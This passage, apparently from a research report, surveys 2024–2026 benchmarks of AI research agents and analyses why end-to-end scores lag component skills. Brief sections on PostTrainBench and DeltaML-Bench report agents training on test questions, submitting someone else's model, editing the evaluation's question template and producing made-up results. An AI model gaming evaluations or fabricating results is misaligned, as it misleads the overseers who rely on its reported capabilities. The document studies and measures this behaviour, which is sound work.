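OpenAI has since replaced much of the benchmark for its own use. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes MLE-Bench Revised, which has 72 problems. OpenAI kept the original tasks that best separate strong models from weak ones and replaced others with machine-learning problems released in 2025 and 2026, including an Arc Institute challenge on modelling cells. A model is less likely to have read the winning solutions to these newer problems.

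Each agent may submit up to three times and see its score on the test set. This gives every agent the same small amount of test-set feedback, which is easier to enforce than a ban.

The revised version replaces medals with a percentile rank. OpenAI first runs a harness that spends extra computing time to produce a range of strong solutions to each problem, then ranks an agent working without that harness among those solutions. A small improvement in the predictions now produces a small improvement in the score, so a difference of 0.00004 would no longer decide a case like the cactus competition. But the score no longer compares agents with people, and it can't continue the series from 8.7% to 70.7%, because a percentile among strong AI solutions has no fixed relation to a medal rate. OpenAI considers the revised version closer to saturation than the original, though more informative. It describes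 no separate score for valid files, so the benchmark no longer offers a gap to measure.

### CORE-Bench and its three levels

CORE-Bench is better suited to measuring the gap because its component and end-to-end tasks use the same papers, questions and grader. To build it, Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) wrote questions about the results that the code from 90 papers produces, such as a model's test accuracy or a correlation shown in a plot. They set aside 45 of the papers for testing.

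At the easy level, the agent receives the output of a successful run and only has to find the answers in it. At the medium level, it receives instructions for running the code and a file that sets up the right software. At the hard level, it has only the code, the data and a readme file, so it has to install the software, work out the right command, run it and find the answers. An agent completes a task only if it answers every question correctly. The easy level therefore gives a component score for reading results, and the hard level gives the end-to-end score.

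These were the results on the test papers in 2024.

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, GPT-4o | 60.0% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| CORE-Agent, GPT-4o mini | 44.4% | 32.6% | 16.3% |
| AutoGPT, GPT-4o | 35.6% | 37.8% | 6.7% |

CORE-Agent is a version of the general-purpose AutoGPT harness that Siegel and colleagues adapted to the benchmark. With GPT-4o, it scored 38.5 points higher on the easy level than on the hard level, a ratio of 2.8 or a log-odds difference of 1.7. Almost all of that gap was between the medium and hard levels. GPT-4o could run code when someone else had prepared the software, but without that help it often tried to install the same library repeatedly until its budget ran out. Raising the limit from $4 to $10 per task only increased its score on a separate set of papers from 26% to 31%. Successful attempts cost $0.54 on average and failed ones $2.59.

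### How the hard level went from 21% to 95%

Princeton's researchers later rebuilt CORE-Agent on a different software library and used it to compare newer models. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher outside the team, then ran several of Anthropic's models in Claude Code, the company's coding harness. Princeton lists one run for each combination of model and harness.

| Model | Hard level, CORE-Agent | Hard level, Claude Code |
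|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 44.4% | 62.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 42.2% | 77.8% |

In Claude Code, the newest model, Opus 4.5, solved 35 of the 45 tasks, 36 percentage points more than with CORE-Agent and at about half the cost. The CORE-Agent scores alone showed no progress after August. With 45 tasks and one run each, differences of ten points could be chance, but a 36-point difference is too large for that.

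On 3 December 2025, Sayash Kapoor, one of CORE-Bench's creators, announced on the *Insights* page of Princeton's agent leaderboard that the benchmark was solved. The full announcement, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, gives two possible reasons why scores differed between the Claude Code and CORE-Agent harnesses. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hold stronger ones back.

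The rest of the rise came from corrected grading. Siegel and colleagues had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within the range they would expect from those runs. When all three runs gave the same number, the range was that single number, so the grader rejected correct answers that differed from it by a rounding error. Other questions were vague enough to have more than one reasonable answer. The team found such problems in eight tasks and accepted Opus 4.5's answers to all of them. They also removed a task whose data had disappeared from the web. The score rose from 35 out of 45 to 42 out of 44, or 95.5%.

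Of the 74-point rise since 2024, about 21 points come from replacing GPT-4o with Opus 4.5 and rebuilding CORE-Agent, 36 from switching to Claude Code, and 18 from changes in grading. This split depends on the order in which the steps are counted. The 36-point gain required both the new model and a harness that suited it, since Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent.

Regrading the 2024 results would not narrow the gap much. Even if GPT-4o had given acceptable answers to all eight disputed tasks, its hard-level score would have been about 40%. Its regraded score would probably be much closer to 21%, because GPT-4o usually failed before it had any results to report. Kapoor notes that faults like these tend to show up only when agents are good enough to reach a benchmark's last tasks.

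The announcement gives no easy-level score for Opus 4.5, but with 95.5% on the hard level, the gap can be at most 4.5 points, compared with 38.5 for GPT-4o. On the original grading, it could be as large as 22 points, which is still clearly narrower than GPT-4o's. The end-to-end score nearly reached the maximum on CORE-Bench, whereas on MLE-bench it was still some 30 points short when the gap narrowed.

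### How much of research CORE-Bench covers

The agent on CORE-Bench repeats an analysis that someone else has already made to work, without choosing a question, designing an experiment or writing the main code. Siegel and colleagues selected the papers from CodeOcean, a site where researchers publish code together with the software it needs, keeping 90 of 5,090 entries. They required code that runs in under 45 minutes with a fairly simple command, gives nearly the same results every time and labels its output clearly. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises this as a selection bias towards projects that were already reproducible.

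Ordinary papers are harder to reproduce than those in CORE-Bench. Siegel and colleagues examined a 2022 challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce machine-learning papers that came with code and data. Of the 28 papers, 18 were fully reproducible, and for six, the volunteers could not reproduce everything even after contacting the authors. CORE-Bench also requires only a few selected results from each paper, so an agent can complete a task without reproducing most of the paper's findings.

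## Did the gap reappear on harder and newer tests?

Princeton's researchers declared CORE-Bench solved in December 2025, and by July 2026 OpenAI had replaced much of MLE-bench. On newer tests, agents again finish much less than their component skills would suggest. Some of this shortfall comes from the move to harder tasks, but the reasons for failure have also changed. Agents using 2025 models often failed to produce any valid result on new research tasks. By mid-2026, agents could run hundreds of experiments with almost no help, but their papers were still poor, mainly because they chose weak experiments and dropped good ideas too early.

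### How a harder test widens the gap

The gap between component and end-to-end scores can grow when benchmarks switch to longer tasks, even if agents improve at every step. For example, if an agent gets 90% of steps right and its successor gets 97% right, the formula pⁿ gives full-completion rates of 28% and 69% on 12-step tasks, so the gap falls from 62 points to 28. On 100-step tasks, the successor would complete only 5%, and its gap would be 92 points. Comparing the old agent on the shorter test with the new agent on the longer one would therefore show the gap growing by half. Comparing implied per-step reliability would avoid this mistake, since it is 97% for the newer agent on both tests, but few new benchmarks come with the numbers needed to calculate it.

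In July 2026, OpenAI changed the tests it uses to judge whether its models could help improve AI. The new set includes MLE-Bench Revised, PostTrainBench Lite (a version of a newer benchmark), and a task based on the small language model NanoGPT. Scores from before and after the change don't form a single series.

If the gap is due only to longer tasks, each new generation of models should score higher on the same tasks in a new test, and agents should fail at every kind of step, including installing software and debugging. If agents instead lack some separate ability, such as judging which experiment is worth running, they should complete the engineering but fail at a few particular decisions.

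### ResearchGym

For *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) chose five papers from 1,387 that leading conferences had singled out in 2025. The topics include splitting materials-science text into units a model can read and explaining a model's predictions about time series. They deleted each paper's method from its code, then checked that the task was still feasible by putting the method back and confirming that it came close to the published scores.

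The agent has to devise its own method, implement it and beat the older methods left in the code, with one graphics processor and at most 24 hours. The software it needs is preinstalled, which removes the obstacle that stopped GPT-4o on CORE-Bench. The five tasks contain 39 subtasks, which usually apply the same method to different data. A subtask counts as completed if the agent produces a valid result, however bad, so the completion rate is a component score much like the valid-submission rate on MLE-bench.

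In 15 ResearchGym runs with GPT-5, three per task, the agent completed 26.5% of subtasks on average and beat the older methods once (6.7%). The gap is 19.8 points, a ratio of 4.0 and a log-odds difference of 1.6, compared with 65.9 points, 4.9 and 3.2 for o1-preview on MLE-bench. The gap is therefore smaller on all three measures, even though the component and end-to-end scores were both lower. Its size is very uncertain, because with one success in 15, the true success rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 32%.

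In its one success, on the time-series task, the agent also beat the method from the original paper, which the conference had chosen for a spotlight presentation. GPT-5 could evidently do research at this level occasionally, but not reliably. Garikaparthi and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.2 in Codex, two newer models run in their developers' own harnesses.

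The agent failed partly because the tasks were long. It lost track of parallel experiments, managed its time badly and reached the limit on how much text the model can take in at once. It was also impatient and overconfident in weak hypotheses. Its performance stopped improving after about nine hours. It produced valid results for only about a quarter of the subtasks, so poor execution alone would have kept its success rate low.

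### PostTrainBench from 2025 to mid-2026

Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) had agents do this for four small base models, the largest with about four billion parameters. In each run, the agent has ten hours on a single Nvidia H100 processor to train one of the models to score as high as possible on one of seven tests. It has web access but is given no starting code, training data or recipe. The overall score weights the seven tests differently.

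The base models score 7.5%, and the versions their own developers post-trained score 51.1%. The last column below shows the share of that gain each agent achieved. Because of how Rank and colleagues weighted the seven tests, this share equals the simple average of the shares on each test.

| Agent | Score | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 9.9% | 6% |
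| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 17.1% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 23.2% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 28.6% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 32.9% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 36.2% | 66% |

The best score in the table nearly quadrupled in the ten months between Anthropic's release of Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. The first three scores come from Rank and colleagues and the others from *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper about a newer agent. The two sources agree to within about a point on the models that appear in both, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The tasks stayed the same, and the first five agents used the same harness, Claude Code, although Anthropic updates it regularly.

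PostTrainBench compares agents with the official models but doesn't score the parts of the work separately, so it can't show whether the gap between component and end-to-end scores narrowed. Its results do show that a low score on a new test can rise quickly without any change to the test, as the longer-tasks explanation predicts.

The early gains look less impressive against base models that are shown a few worked examples. Many base models fail because they don't answer in the required format. They score 8.5% on a multiple-choice science test where guessing earns 25%. When Rank and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt, the base models' overall score rose from 7.5% to 18.1% without any training. Claude Opus 4.5's score of 17.1% was no better. Opus 4.6 covered 15% of the distance from this higher baseline to the official models' score, and GPT-5.6 Sol covered 55%.

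Progress also varied by test.

| Skill tested | Base models | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5% | 75.9% | 94.4% | 85.0% |
| Writing Python functions | 12.8% | 24.7% | 64.0% | 71.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5% | 25.5% | 30.1% | 36.2% |
| School mathematics | 20.4% | 41.0% | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Health advice | 9.5% | 18.8% | 27.4% | 43.3% |
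| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.8% | 26.4% | 70.2% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 29.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's models beat the official ones on function calling, where much of the task is to produce output in an exact format. They closed only about a fifth of the gap to the official models on competition mathematics.

The official models are also an imperfect baseline for the agent. Their developers used thousands of hours of processor time, compared with the agent's ten, so a score below 51.1% doesn't mean that a human expert would have done better in the same ten hours. But the developers had to make one model good at many things, while the agent can train a separate model for each test, so reaching 51.1% wouldn't show that an agent is as good as a post-training team.

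### What went wrong in a ten-hour run

Rank and colleagues describe a run in which the agent repaired every fault it met but planned poorly. Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to train Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. It found a suitable data set, wrote a filter to remove the test questions, and started training on about 203,000 examples. The job timed out at 38% after almost six hours. It would have needed nearly 15 hours in total, according to the progress display, and a short calculation would have ruled it out. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished training, then fixed an error caused by a missing configuration file. A last training run raised the score to 37.3%, from 0% at the start.

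Some low scores reflect rule-breaking. Rank and colleagues use a language model to check for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or submitting someone else's finished model. Flagged runs receive the base model's score. According to the PostTrainBench website, Opus 4.6 was flagged 12 times in 84 runs. An agent's score could therefore rise between versions because it cheats less, even if its skill at training models hasn't changed.

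The website also records changes that affect comparisons. In March 2026 the organisers reran tests of five agents because some of the agents had edited the template that formats questions for the model. They also list two results for GPT-5.5, one from a run in which a person prompted the agent to continue whenever it stopped early. Comparing that result with an unprompted run would credit the model with persistence that the person supplied.

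### Agents rarely changed their approach

The agents in the early runs put most of their effort into choosing data and adjusting settings. According to the PostTrainBench website, they all began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked examples, and kept refining it. Sonnet 4.6 tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, on a third of its tasks, while Opus 4.6, a stronger agent overall, tried it on 3%.

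*TrainExplorer* offers evidence that this habit lowered scores. Its agent has a library of more than 300 papers on training methods, from which it lists strategies before it starts. It then changes one part of the process at a time to see which changes help. With GLM-5.2 and the usual ten hours, this agent scored 39.0%, compared with 31.7% for the same model in Claude Code. It switched strategy in 37.5% of cases, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code.

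The 7-point improvement is larger than the difference between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and it came without a better model. On the smallest base model, the full system scored 37.8%, compared with 32.5% without the planning stage and 34.2% without the rule of changing one thing at a time. So a wider choice of methods and better-controlled experiments both seem to help. But the library also supplied knowledge that people had already selected, so the result doesn't show that the agent became better at thinking of new approaches.

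### Two questions from unpublished papers

PostTrainBench always gives the agent a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent without one, using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agent worked on each question and wrote a paper, which one of the original paper's authors then reviewed like a conference submission. The answers were unpublished, so the agent could not have learned them from the web or its training data.

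One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to TabPFN, a model for tabular data, has drifted away from what it was built on. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each in OpenClaw, a harness that can run models from different developers. It had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 for model calls, plus a separate budget for GPUs.

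The agents handled the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical obstacle that a person had to remove was a known bug in OpenClaw. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators beforehand whether the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, and nine of the 11 who answered expected that they would. The agents' success with the engineering is a marked change from ResearchGym, where an agent with GPT-5 usually failed to produce valid results. But the model, the harness and the tasks all differed, and Kirgis and colleagues had a far larger budget for model calls, so comparing the two studies doesn't show how much agents improved.

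The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the personas paper 2 out of 6 (reject) and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6 (strong reject). They liked the agents' first hypotheses, which resembled their own early ideas, and found a few minor results interesting. They mainly criticized the choice of data and experiments, the conclusions and the writing. In the TabPFN run, the agent tried some signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy".

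Kirgis and colleagues trace the failures to five causes:

- **Poor judgment about what makes a publishable result.** The agents tested their ideas on small sets of hand-picked or artificial data and treated the weak results as findings.
- **Uncreative responses to criticism.** AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later did. The agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
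- **Failure to start again.** The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It spent the rest of the run defending a negative result.
- **Poor use of time and money.** Both agents left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.
- **Forgotten instructions.** Both papers exceeded the page limit, which by itself would have led the conference to reject them without review.

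Two failures are weak evidence about a success rate, because an agent that succeeded half the time would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. How badly the papers failed, and the logs that show why, are stronger evidence. No researcher attempted the questions in six days, and the original authors worked for months, so there is no human comparison under the same conditions. The reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to submit a paper whatever they found, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its negative result.

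### A second model on the same question

Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The agent again ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and contributed nothing new. It did find a real data set that had drifted over time, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to data. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake from Opus 4.8 by spending too quickly. It used most of the $3,000 in just over two days, mainly to test different hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper, with nearly 100 hours remaining.

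This is one of the few cases in which two models attempted the same open-ended question. It is weak evidence about progress between generations, because both models are from mid-2026 and the harness changed too. The repeat is more useful as a check on the first result, because it makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the failure.

In trial runs on the same questions, Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning skimmed the literature and wrote papers that were hard to understand. Extended reasoning improved both the literature review and the writing, but the agent still abandoned good ideas early and didn't start again. This is consistent with component skills improving while the same few decisions continue to limit end-to-end performance.

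Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because the company had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Their results may therefore understate what the best models of mid-2026 could do.

### Longer tasks or poor research judgment?

Task length explains much of the evidence. On ResearchGym, agents ran out of context and lost track of parallel experiments. In the NeurIPS runs, agents acknowledged their instructions at the start but ignored them days later. PostTrainBench scores rose with each new Claude model in the series, as expected if the newer tasks are harder but require the same abilities as the older ones. This explanation implies that the gap has moved to longer tasks and will close there too.

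But the agents made their worst decisions early, and the length of the runs doesn't explain that timing. If small errors were piling up, the serious mistakes should have come late. In runs that lasted six days, the personas agent stopped exploring after five hours and the TabPFN agent had rejected all its ideas by hour 14. Both had enough time and money to go back. The agents were also reading accurate criticism of their work from AI reviewers, but they treated serious and minor objections as equally important.

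The difficulty also seems to depend on whether the agent can check its own progress. Kirgis and colleagues list several AI research tasks with a clear score on which agents have beaten human experts, including training a small language model faster. In mathematics, a computer can check each step of a proof. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe how about ten thousand of OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours to produce a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. Translating the proof into a computer-checkable form and checking it took another 17 hours. In their own experiment, Gusev and Bernal Neira gave agents a field or topic but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced formal proofs and draft papers in optimization theory and physical science. The two researchers found no major error in the part they had checked, but had not yet established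 how much of the work was new or useful. Agents can generate and pursue ideas over long periods, so a general lack of creativity is a poor explanation for the two rejected papers.

ResearchGym shows that a clear score is not always enough for an agent to succeed. The agent could grade its own work at any time, yet it beat the older methods in only one of 15 runs, partly because it often failed to produce valid results. Each experiment also takes time, and an agent can test only a small fraction of the possible methods, so it has to guess well which ones to try. The PostTrainBench agents seldom explored alternatives to their first approach.

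The evidence therefore supports a new gap between engineering and research judgment, in addition to the old gap on longer tasks. The evidence for the new gap includes fewer examples and comes mainly from the two NeurIPS questions, while the evidence on longer tasks includes a series of models on fixed tests. Testers have begun to measure both engineering and research judgment. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 on five tasks, including a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speed competition and a set of conceptual arguments.

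The best models still score well below the maximum on newer benchmarks. On the RSI Index, a set of five tasks in autonomous language-model research, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 had the top score in early September, at 35.0%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 32.1%. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 described the model as still "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". By then, agents built on weaker models had completed nearly all the engineering for two conference papers.

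## Did the later gains come mainly from running and repairing experiments?

In the two NeurIPS runs by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents coped with the engineering but failed on research judgment. One explanation for the gains since 2024 is that models became much better at running code, debugging it and producing results, and only a little better at everything else. Indirect evidence supports this explanation up to late 2025. Better execution does not fully explain the gains of 2026, because newer models also designed better experiments when the same separate agent did all the coding in every test. Almost no benchmark publishes the numbers needed to measure what each stage contributed.

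### How to split a gain between stages

Suppose a research task has four stages, and a stage's rate is the share of attempts that succeed at it among those that succeeded at every earlier stage. The end-to-end success rate is the product of the four rates. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the gain between two model generations splits into one part per stage:

ln(E₂/E₁) = ln(d₂/d₁) + ln(c₂/c₁) + ln(x₂/x₁) + ln(a₂/a₁)

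Here E is the end-to-end rate, and d, c, x and a are the rates for design, first code, execution and analysis. The subscripts mark the older and newer generations. Dividing each term by the total gives that stage's share of the gain.

The rates in this example are hypothetical.

| Stage | Older model | Newer model | Improvement factor | Log of factor | Share of gain | Share of remaining shortfall |
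|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 60% | 70% | 1.17 | 0.15 | 7% | 25% |
| First code | 50% | 80% | 1.60 | 0.47 | 23% | 15% |
| Execution | 20% | 70% | 3.50 | 1.25 | 61% | 25% |
| Analysis | 50% | 60% | 1.20 | 0.18 | 9% | 35% |
| Whole task | 3.0% | 23.5% | 7.84 | 2.06 | 100% | 100% |

Execution accounts for 61% of the gain. If only execution had improved, the newer model would complete 10.5% of tasks, and if everything except execution had improved, it would complete 6.7%. The last column applies the same method to the gap between the newer model and a perfect one. By this measure, analysis is now the largest obstacle, although it contributed only 9% of the gain.

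This method requires a pass or fail for every stage of every attempt, for two model generations on the same tasks in the same harness. Separately graded component scores aren't enough, because they don't show whether the attempts with good designs also had good code. The tester also needs a rule for repairs. One option is to pass the first version of the code if it attempts the right method, even if it has bugs, and to count all later work up to a valid result as execution. A judge who sees only the final code can't apply that rule, because the final code doesn't show which bugs were repaired.

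EXP-Bench comes closest to supplying these data. It added its criteria one at a time. The design, conclusion and code had to be correct first, and requiring the code to run as well cut the remaining score by only half. But EXP-Bench tested only one generation of models, and the drop attributed to each criterion depends on the order in which the criteria are added. If it had checked first whether the code ran, execution would have accounted for much more of the drop, because o3-mini's code ran only 15% of the time. PaperBench scores code, execution and results separately, but developers haven't published all three scores for the 2026 models tested on it.

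AstaBench allows a rough estimate for 2024–2025. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 in the ReAct harness, scores rose by a factor of 1.8 for writing short pieces of code (DS-1000) and 7.0 for getting research repositories to run (SUPER-Expert). If first code and execution improved by these same factors, execution would account for more than half of the whole gain unless design and analysis together improved by a factor of at least 3.9. They could have, since design and analysis scores on EXP-Bench were both only around 20% or lower in early 2025. SUPER-Expert tasks also involve reading and editing code, so some of the 7.0 improvement belongs to other stages.

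### Debugging real research bugs

OpenAI has used two tests of debugging based on its own research. The first, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, contained 20 problems, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day. The model received the code and the records of past runs, and had to explain what had gone wrong, such as an unexpected loss of performance or a subtle bug. OpenAI reported that the best score in December 2025 was 8%, from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

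In July 2026, OpenAI introduced a test of 41 real bugs from its research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra did clearly better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 but left many of the difficult bugs unsolved. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41, according to its system card. This was clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol but still below the score that OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" capability in AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines that level as equivalent to a capable mid-career research engineer.

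The difference between 8% and 78% doesn't measure progress, because the tests differ. The first asked for a diagnosis, while the second asks for a fix and includes bugs that took only hours to solve. OpenAI also found on review that some problems in the first test were unsolvable under the test conditions. Those faults alone are unlikely to explain the low score. A score of 8% is 1.6 problems out of 20, which would be 78% of the solvable problems only if about 18 of the 20 were unsolvable.

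The better evidence is the rise on the newer test, where GPT-5.6 Sol beat its predecessors and GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on the same kind of bug. This shows that one execution skill improved quickly during 2026, but because the test doesn't cover design, we can't tell from it whether that skill improved faster than design did.

OpenAI's results on PostTrainBench Lite, which gives a model five hours to train a small base model, allow a limited comparison of execution and design. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra were better than GPT-5.5 at preparing training data and at carrying out experiments in the time available, but OpenAI observed that they "often collapse to a narrow set of strategies". This is what we would expect if the gains came mainly from execution, although choosing training data is partly design.

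### What Qiushi Engine left out

Qiushi Engine's results on E2E-Bench-Hard show where a 2026 agent still lost marks. Li and colleagues classified the 91 rubric items that the agent missed. The most common types are listed below.

| What was missing | Tasks affected, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs or statistical tests | 16 |
| Core components, often ones that needed outside models or data | 11 |
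| Required metrics | 10 |
| Ablations (removing one part of a method to see its effect) and similar checks | 8 |

The agent usually obtained the data, built the main method and the baselines, and took the primary measurements, but it often didn't run the experiment enough times or under enough conditions.

Li and colleagues attribute the missing repeats and ablations mainly to limited resources, because agents tend to leave this work until last. But the agent finished normally in 37 of the 40 runs. The other three reached their step limit, and one of them met every item. On its lowest-scoring task, about prompts for classifying text, the agent stopped after 13 steps with six of 12 items met, and the judge found no accuracy measurement. Many of the missing repeats therefore seem to come from poor decisions about when an experiment is finished, which better debugging would not fix.

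Other misses had little to do with the agent's ability. One task, on extracting medication information from clinical text, required the older models GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2. The agent couldn't access either, so it missed six items.

Repairs also made up 18% of the labelled steps in Qiushi Engine's logs. Tasks with a larger share of repair steps scored slightly higher, but with 40 tasks, the correlation of 0.24 could be due to chance. The agent met all 16 items on one task with 25 repair steps, and 10 of 15 on another with 22. Such counts are a poor measure of repair skill because an agent makes more repairs when it has more trouble with a task.

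The breakdown covers only one agent. Without the same breakdown for Panda, one of the best agents of 2025 on these tasks, it can't show which kinds of item produced the rise in scores from that agent to Panda.

### How much comes from the harness

A harness can make a model run its code, read the errors and try again, so gains from a better harness can be mistaken for gains from a better model. On AutoExperiment, letting the agent react to errors and debug raised its success rate from 8.3% to 35.3%. This is the most direct evidence that repair improves results, but the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

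Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026) found in *DeltaML-Bench* that changing how an agent searches for improvements can have an equally large effect. Each of their 48 tasks provides a research paper, its code and data, and a published score to beat. They compared two harnesses. Modular, adapted from one by METR, gives the model tools and a basic working loop. ARG, which they built, has the model explore several approaches, backtrack from dead ends and analyse its failures before debugging them. The table shows how often a run beat the published score.

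| Model and time allowed | Modular | ARG |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, four runs of 6 hours | 9.4% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5, two runs of 12 hours | 15.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, four runs of 6 hours | 24.5% | 30.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, two runs of 12 hours | 22.9% | 19.8% |

GPT-5's success rate more than tripled from Modular to ARG, with no change of model. Extra effort doesn't explain the gain. In the six-hour setting, GPT-5 worked for an average of 2.4 hours in ARG and 4.2 hours in Modular, and it processed slightly less text in ARG. A drop in cheating would explain less than half of the 24.5-point rise, even if every run flagged for cheating in Modular had become an honest success in ARG. Automated checks flagged offences such as made-up results in 10.9% of GPT-5's six-hour Modular runs and in none of its ARG runs.

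Moukpe and colleagues did not test ARG's features separately, so the improvement could come from better debugging, which is execution, or from trying more approaches, which is closer to design. Claude Sonnet 4 gained little in the shorter runs and did slightly worse in the longer ones, so the benefit depends on the model.

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of harness made less difference with models from 2026. The team is based at the Chinese company Meituan and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, and is not the team behind Qiushi Engine. They tested seven models on 36 tasks, with three runs of each. In each task, the agent has between two and 12 hours to improve a working but deliberately poor model, algorithm or program. An automatic checker scores the result from 0 to 1, relative to the starting version and an expert's solution.

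The Meituan team ran three of the models in Claude Code, in OpenCode (an open-source harness) and in the harness made by each model's developer. A model's average best score from three runs varied by at most 0.035 between harnesses. Its average over all runs varied somewhat more, with Kimi K2.7 Code gaining 0.055 when it moved from Claude Code to its developer's harness. The three models ranked in the same order in every harness.

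All of these harnesses let a model run code, see what failed and try again, and the comparison suggests that established harnesses now support this about equally well. Better harnesses are therefore a more plausible explanation for the gains up to 2025 than for differences between the leading models of mid-2026. Because all of the harnesses allow repair, the comparison doesn't measure how much repair itself helps.

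The team also had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite the instructions and automatic prompts in Claude Code over four rounds, using three of the tasks. The new version raised the average score of LongCat-2.0, one of the weaker models, by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on others of the same type, with no clear gain on unrelated types. The main new rules were to work out what the checker rewards, to try a larger change when progress stalls, and to protect the best version so far. On one task, after a prompt to reconsider its approach, the agent switched from refining Python code to writing in C, which is faster, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. Here the harness helped the agent choose what to try, and better debugging was not needed.

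### Stage scores for seven models

The Meituan team also scored three parts of each run, using the checker's results and the logs instead of a language model's opinion.

| Part of the work | What a high score requires | Range across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Solution framing | Finding a high-scoring solution early | 0.473–0.612 |
| Execution | Submitting versions that run and are correct, with few build errors | 0.880–0.967 |
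| Feedback control | Keeping the best result and recovering from changes that make it worse | 0.772–0.928 |

By mid-2026, all seven models could usually produce a working version of an idea. Raising the lowest execution score to a perfect 1 would increase it by only 14%, so better execution could add little more on tasks like these.

Framing has the lowest scores, but that doesn't show it is the weakest stage, because the three scores use different scales and none is the kind of stage rate the formula needs. The framing score also depends on how well the agent's solutions perform, so a good idea with a poor implementation gets a low framing score.

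Comparing models with the same framing score is more informative. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on framing at 0.555. GPT-5.5 was better at execution (0.958 to 0.889) but worse at feedback control (0.858 to 0.920). Gemini 3.1 Pro built its code about 7.5 times for each version it submitted, while GPT-5.5 built its code about once every two versions. GPT-5.5's better execution did not give it a clear lead in the final results, where it scored 0.663 to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.652.

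Seven of the 36 tasks involve developing machine-learning models. The seven agents averaged 0.985 on execution in these tasks, their highest score for any type of task, and 0.743 on feedback control, their lowest. They could nearly always produce a version that ran, but were worse at keeping improvements they had made. That weakness is partly one of execution and partly one of interpretation, since the agent has to recognise that a change was a mistake and decide what to restore.

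Another experiment shows why execution is hard to separate from design. Halfway through a run, the team erased the agent's history, its notes and the comments in its code, but kept the code. They then compared the next version of its code with one from an agent that had kept everything. Six of the seven models did better with their memory intact, by margins from 0.036 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.145 for LongCat-2.0. The models had learned what to try next from running experiments. An agent that becomes faster at running code can therefore learn more in the same time and choose better experiments, even if its judgment of the same evidence hasn't changed. Under the stage formula, that improvement would count as a gain in design.

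All of these scores come from June and July 2026, so they show what separated the models then, but not which part had improved since 2024.

### Better experiments with the coding held fixed

The best evidence that execution isn't the whole explanation comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which splits the work between two agents. The Researcher, which is the model under test, describes an experiment in general terms, reads the results and decides what to do next. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8 in the same harness, writes and runs all the experiment code. Any difference between Researchers should therefore come from how they design and interpret experiments.

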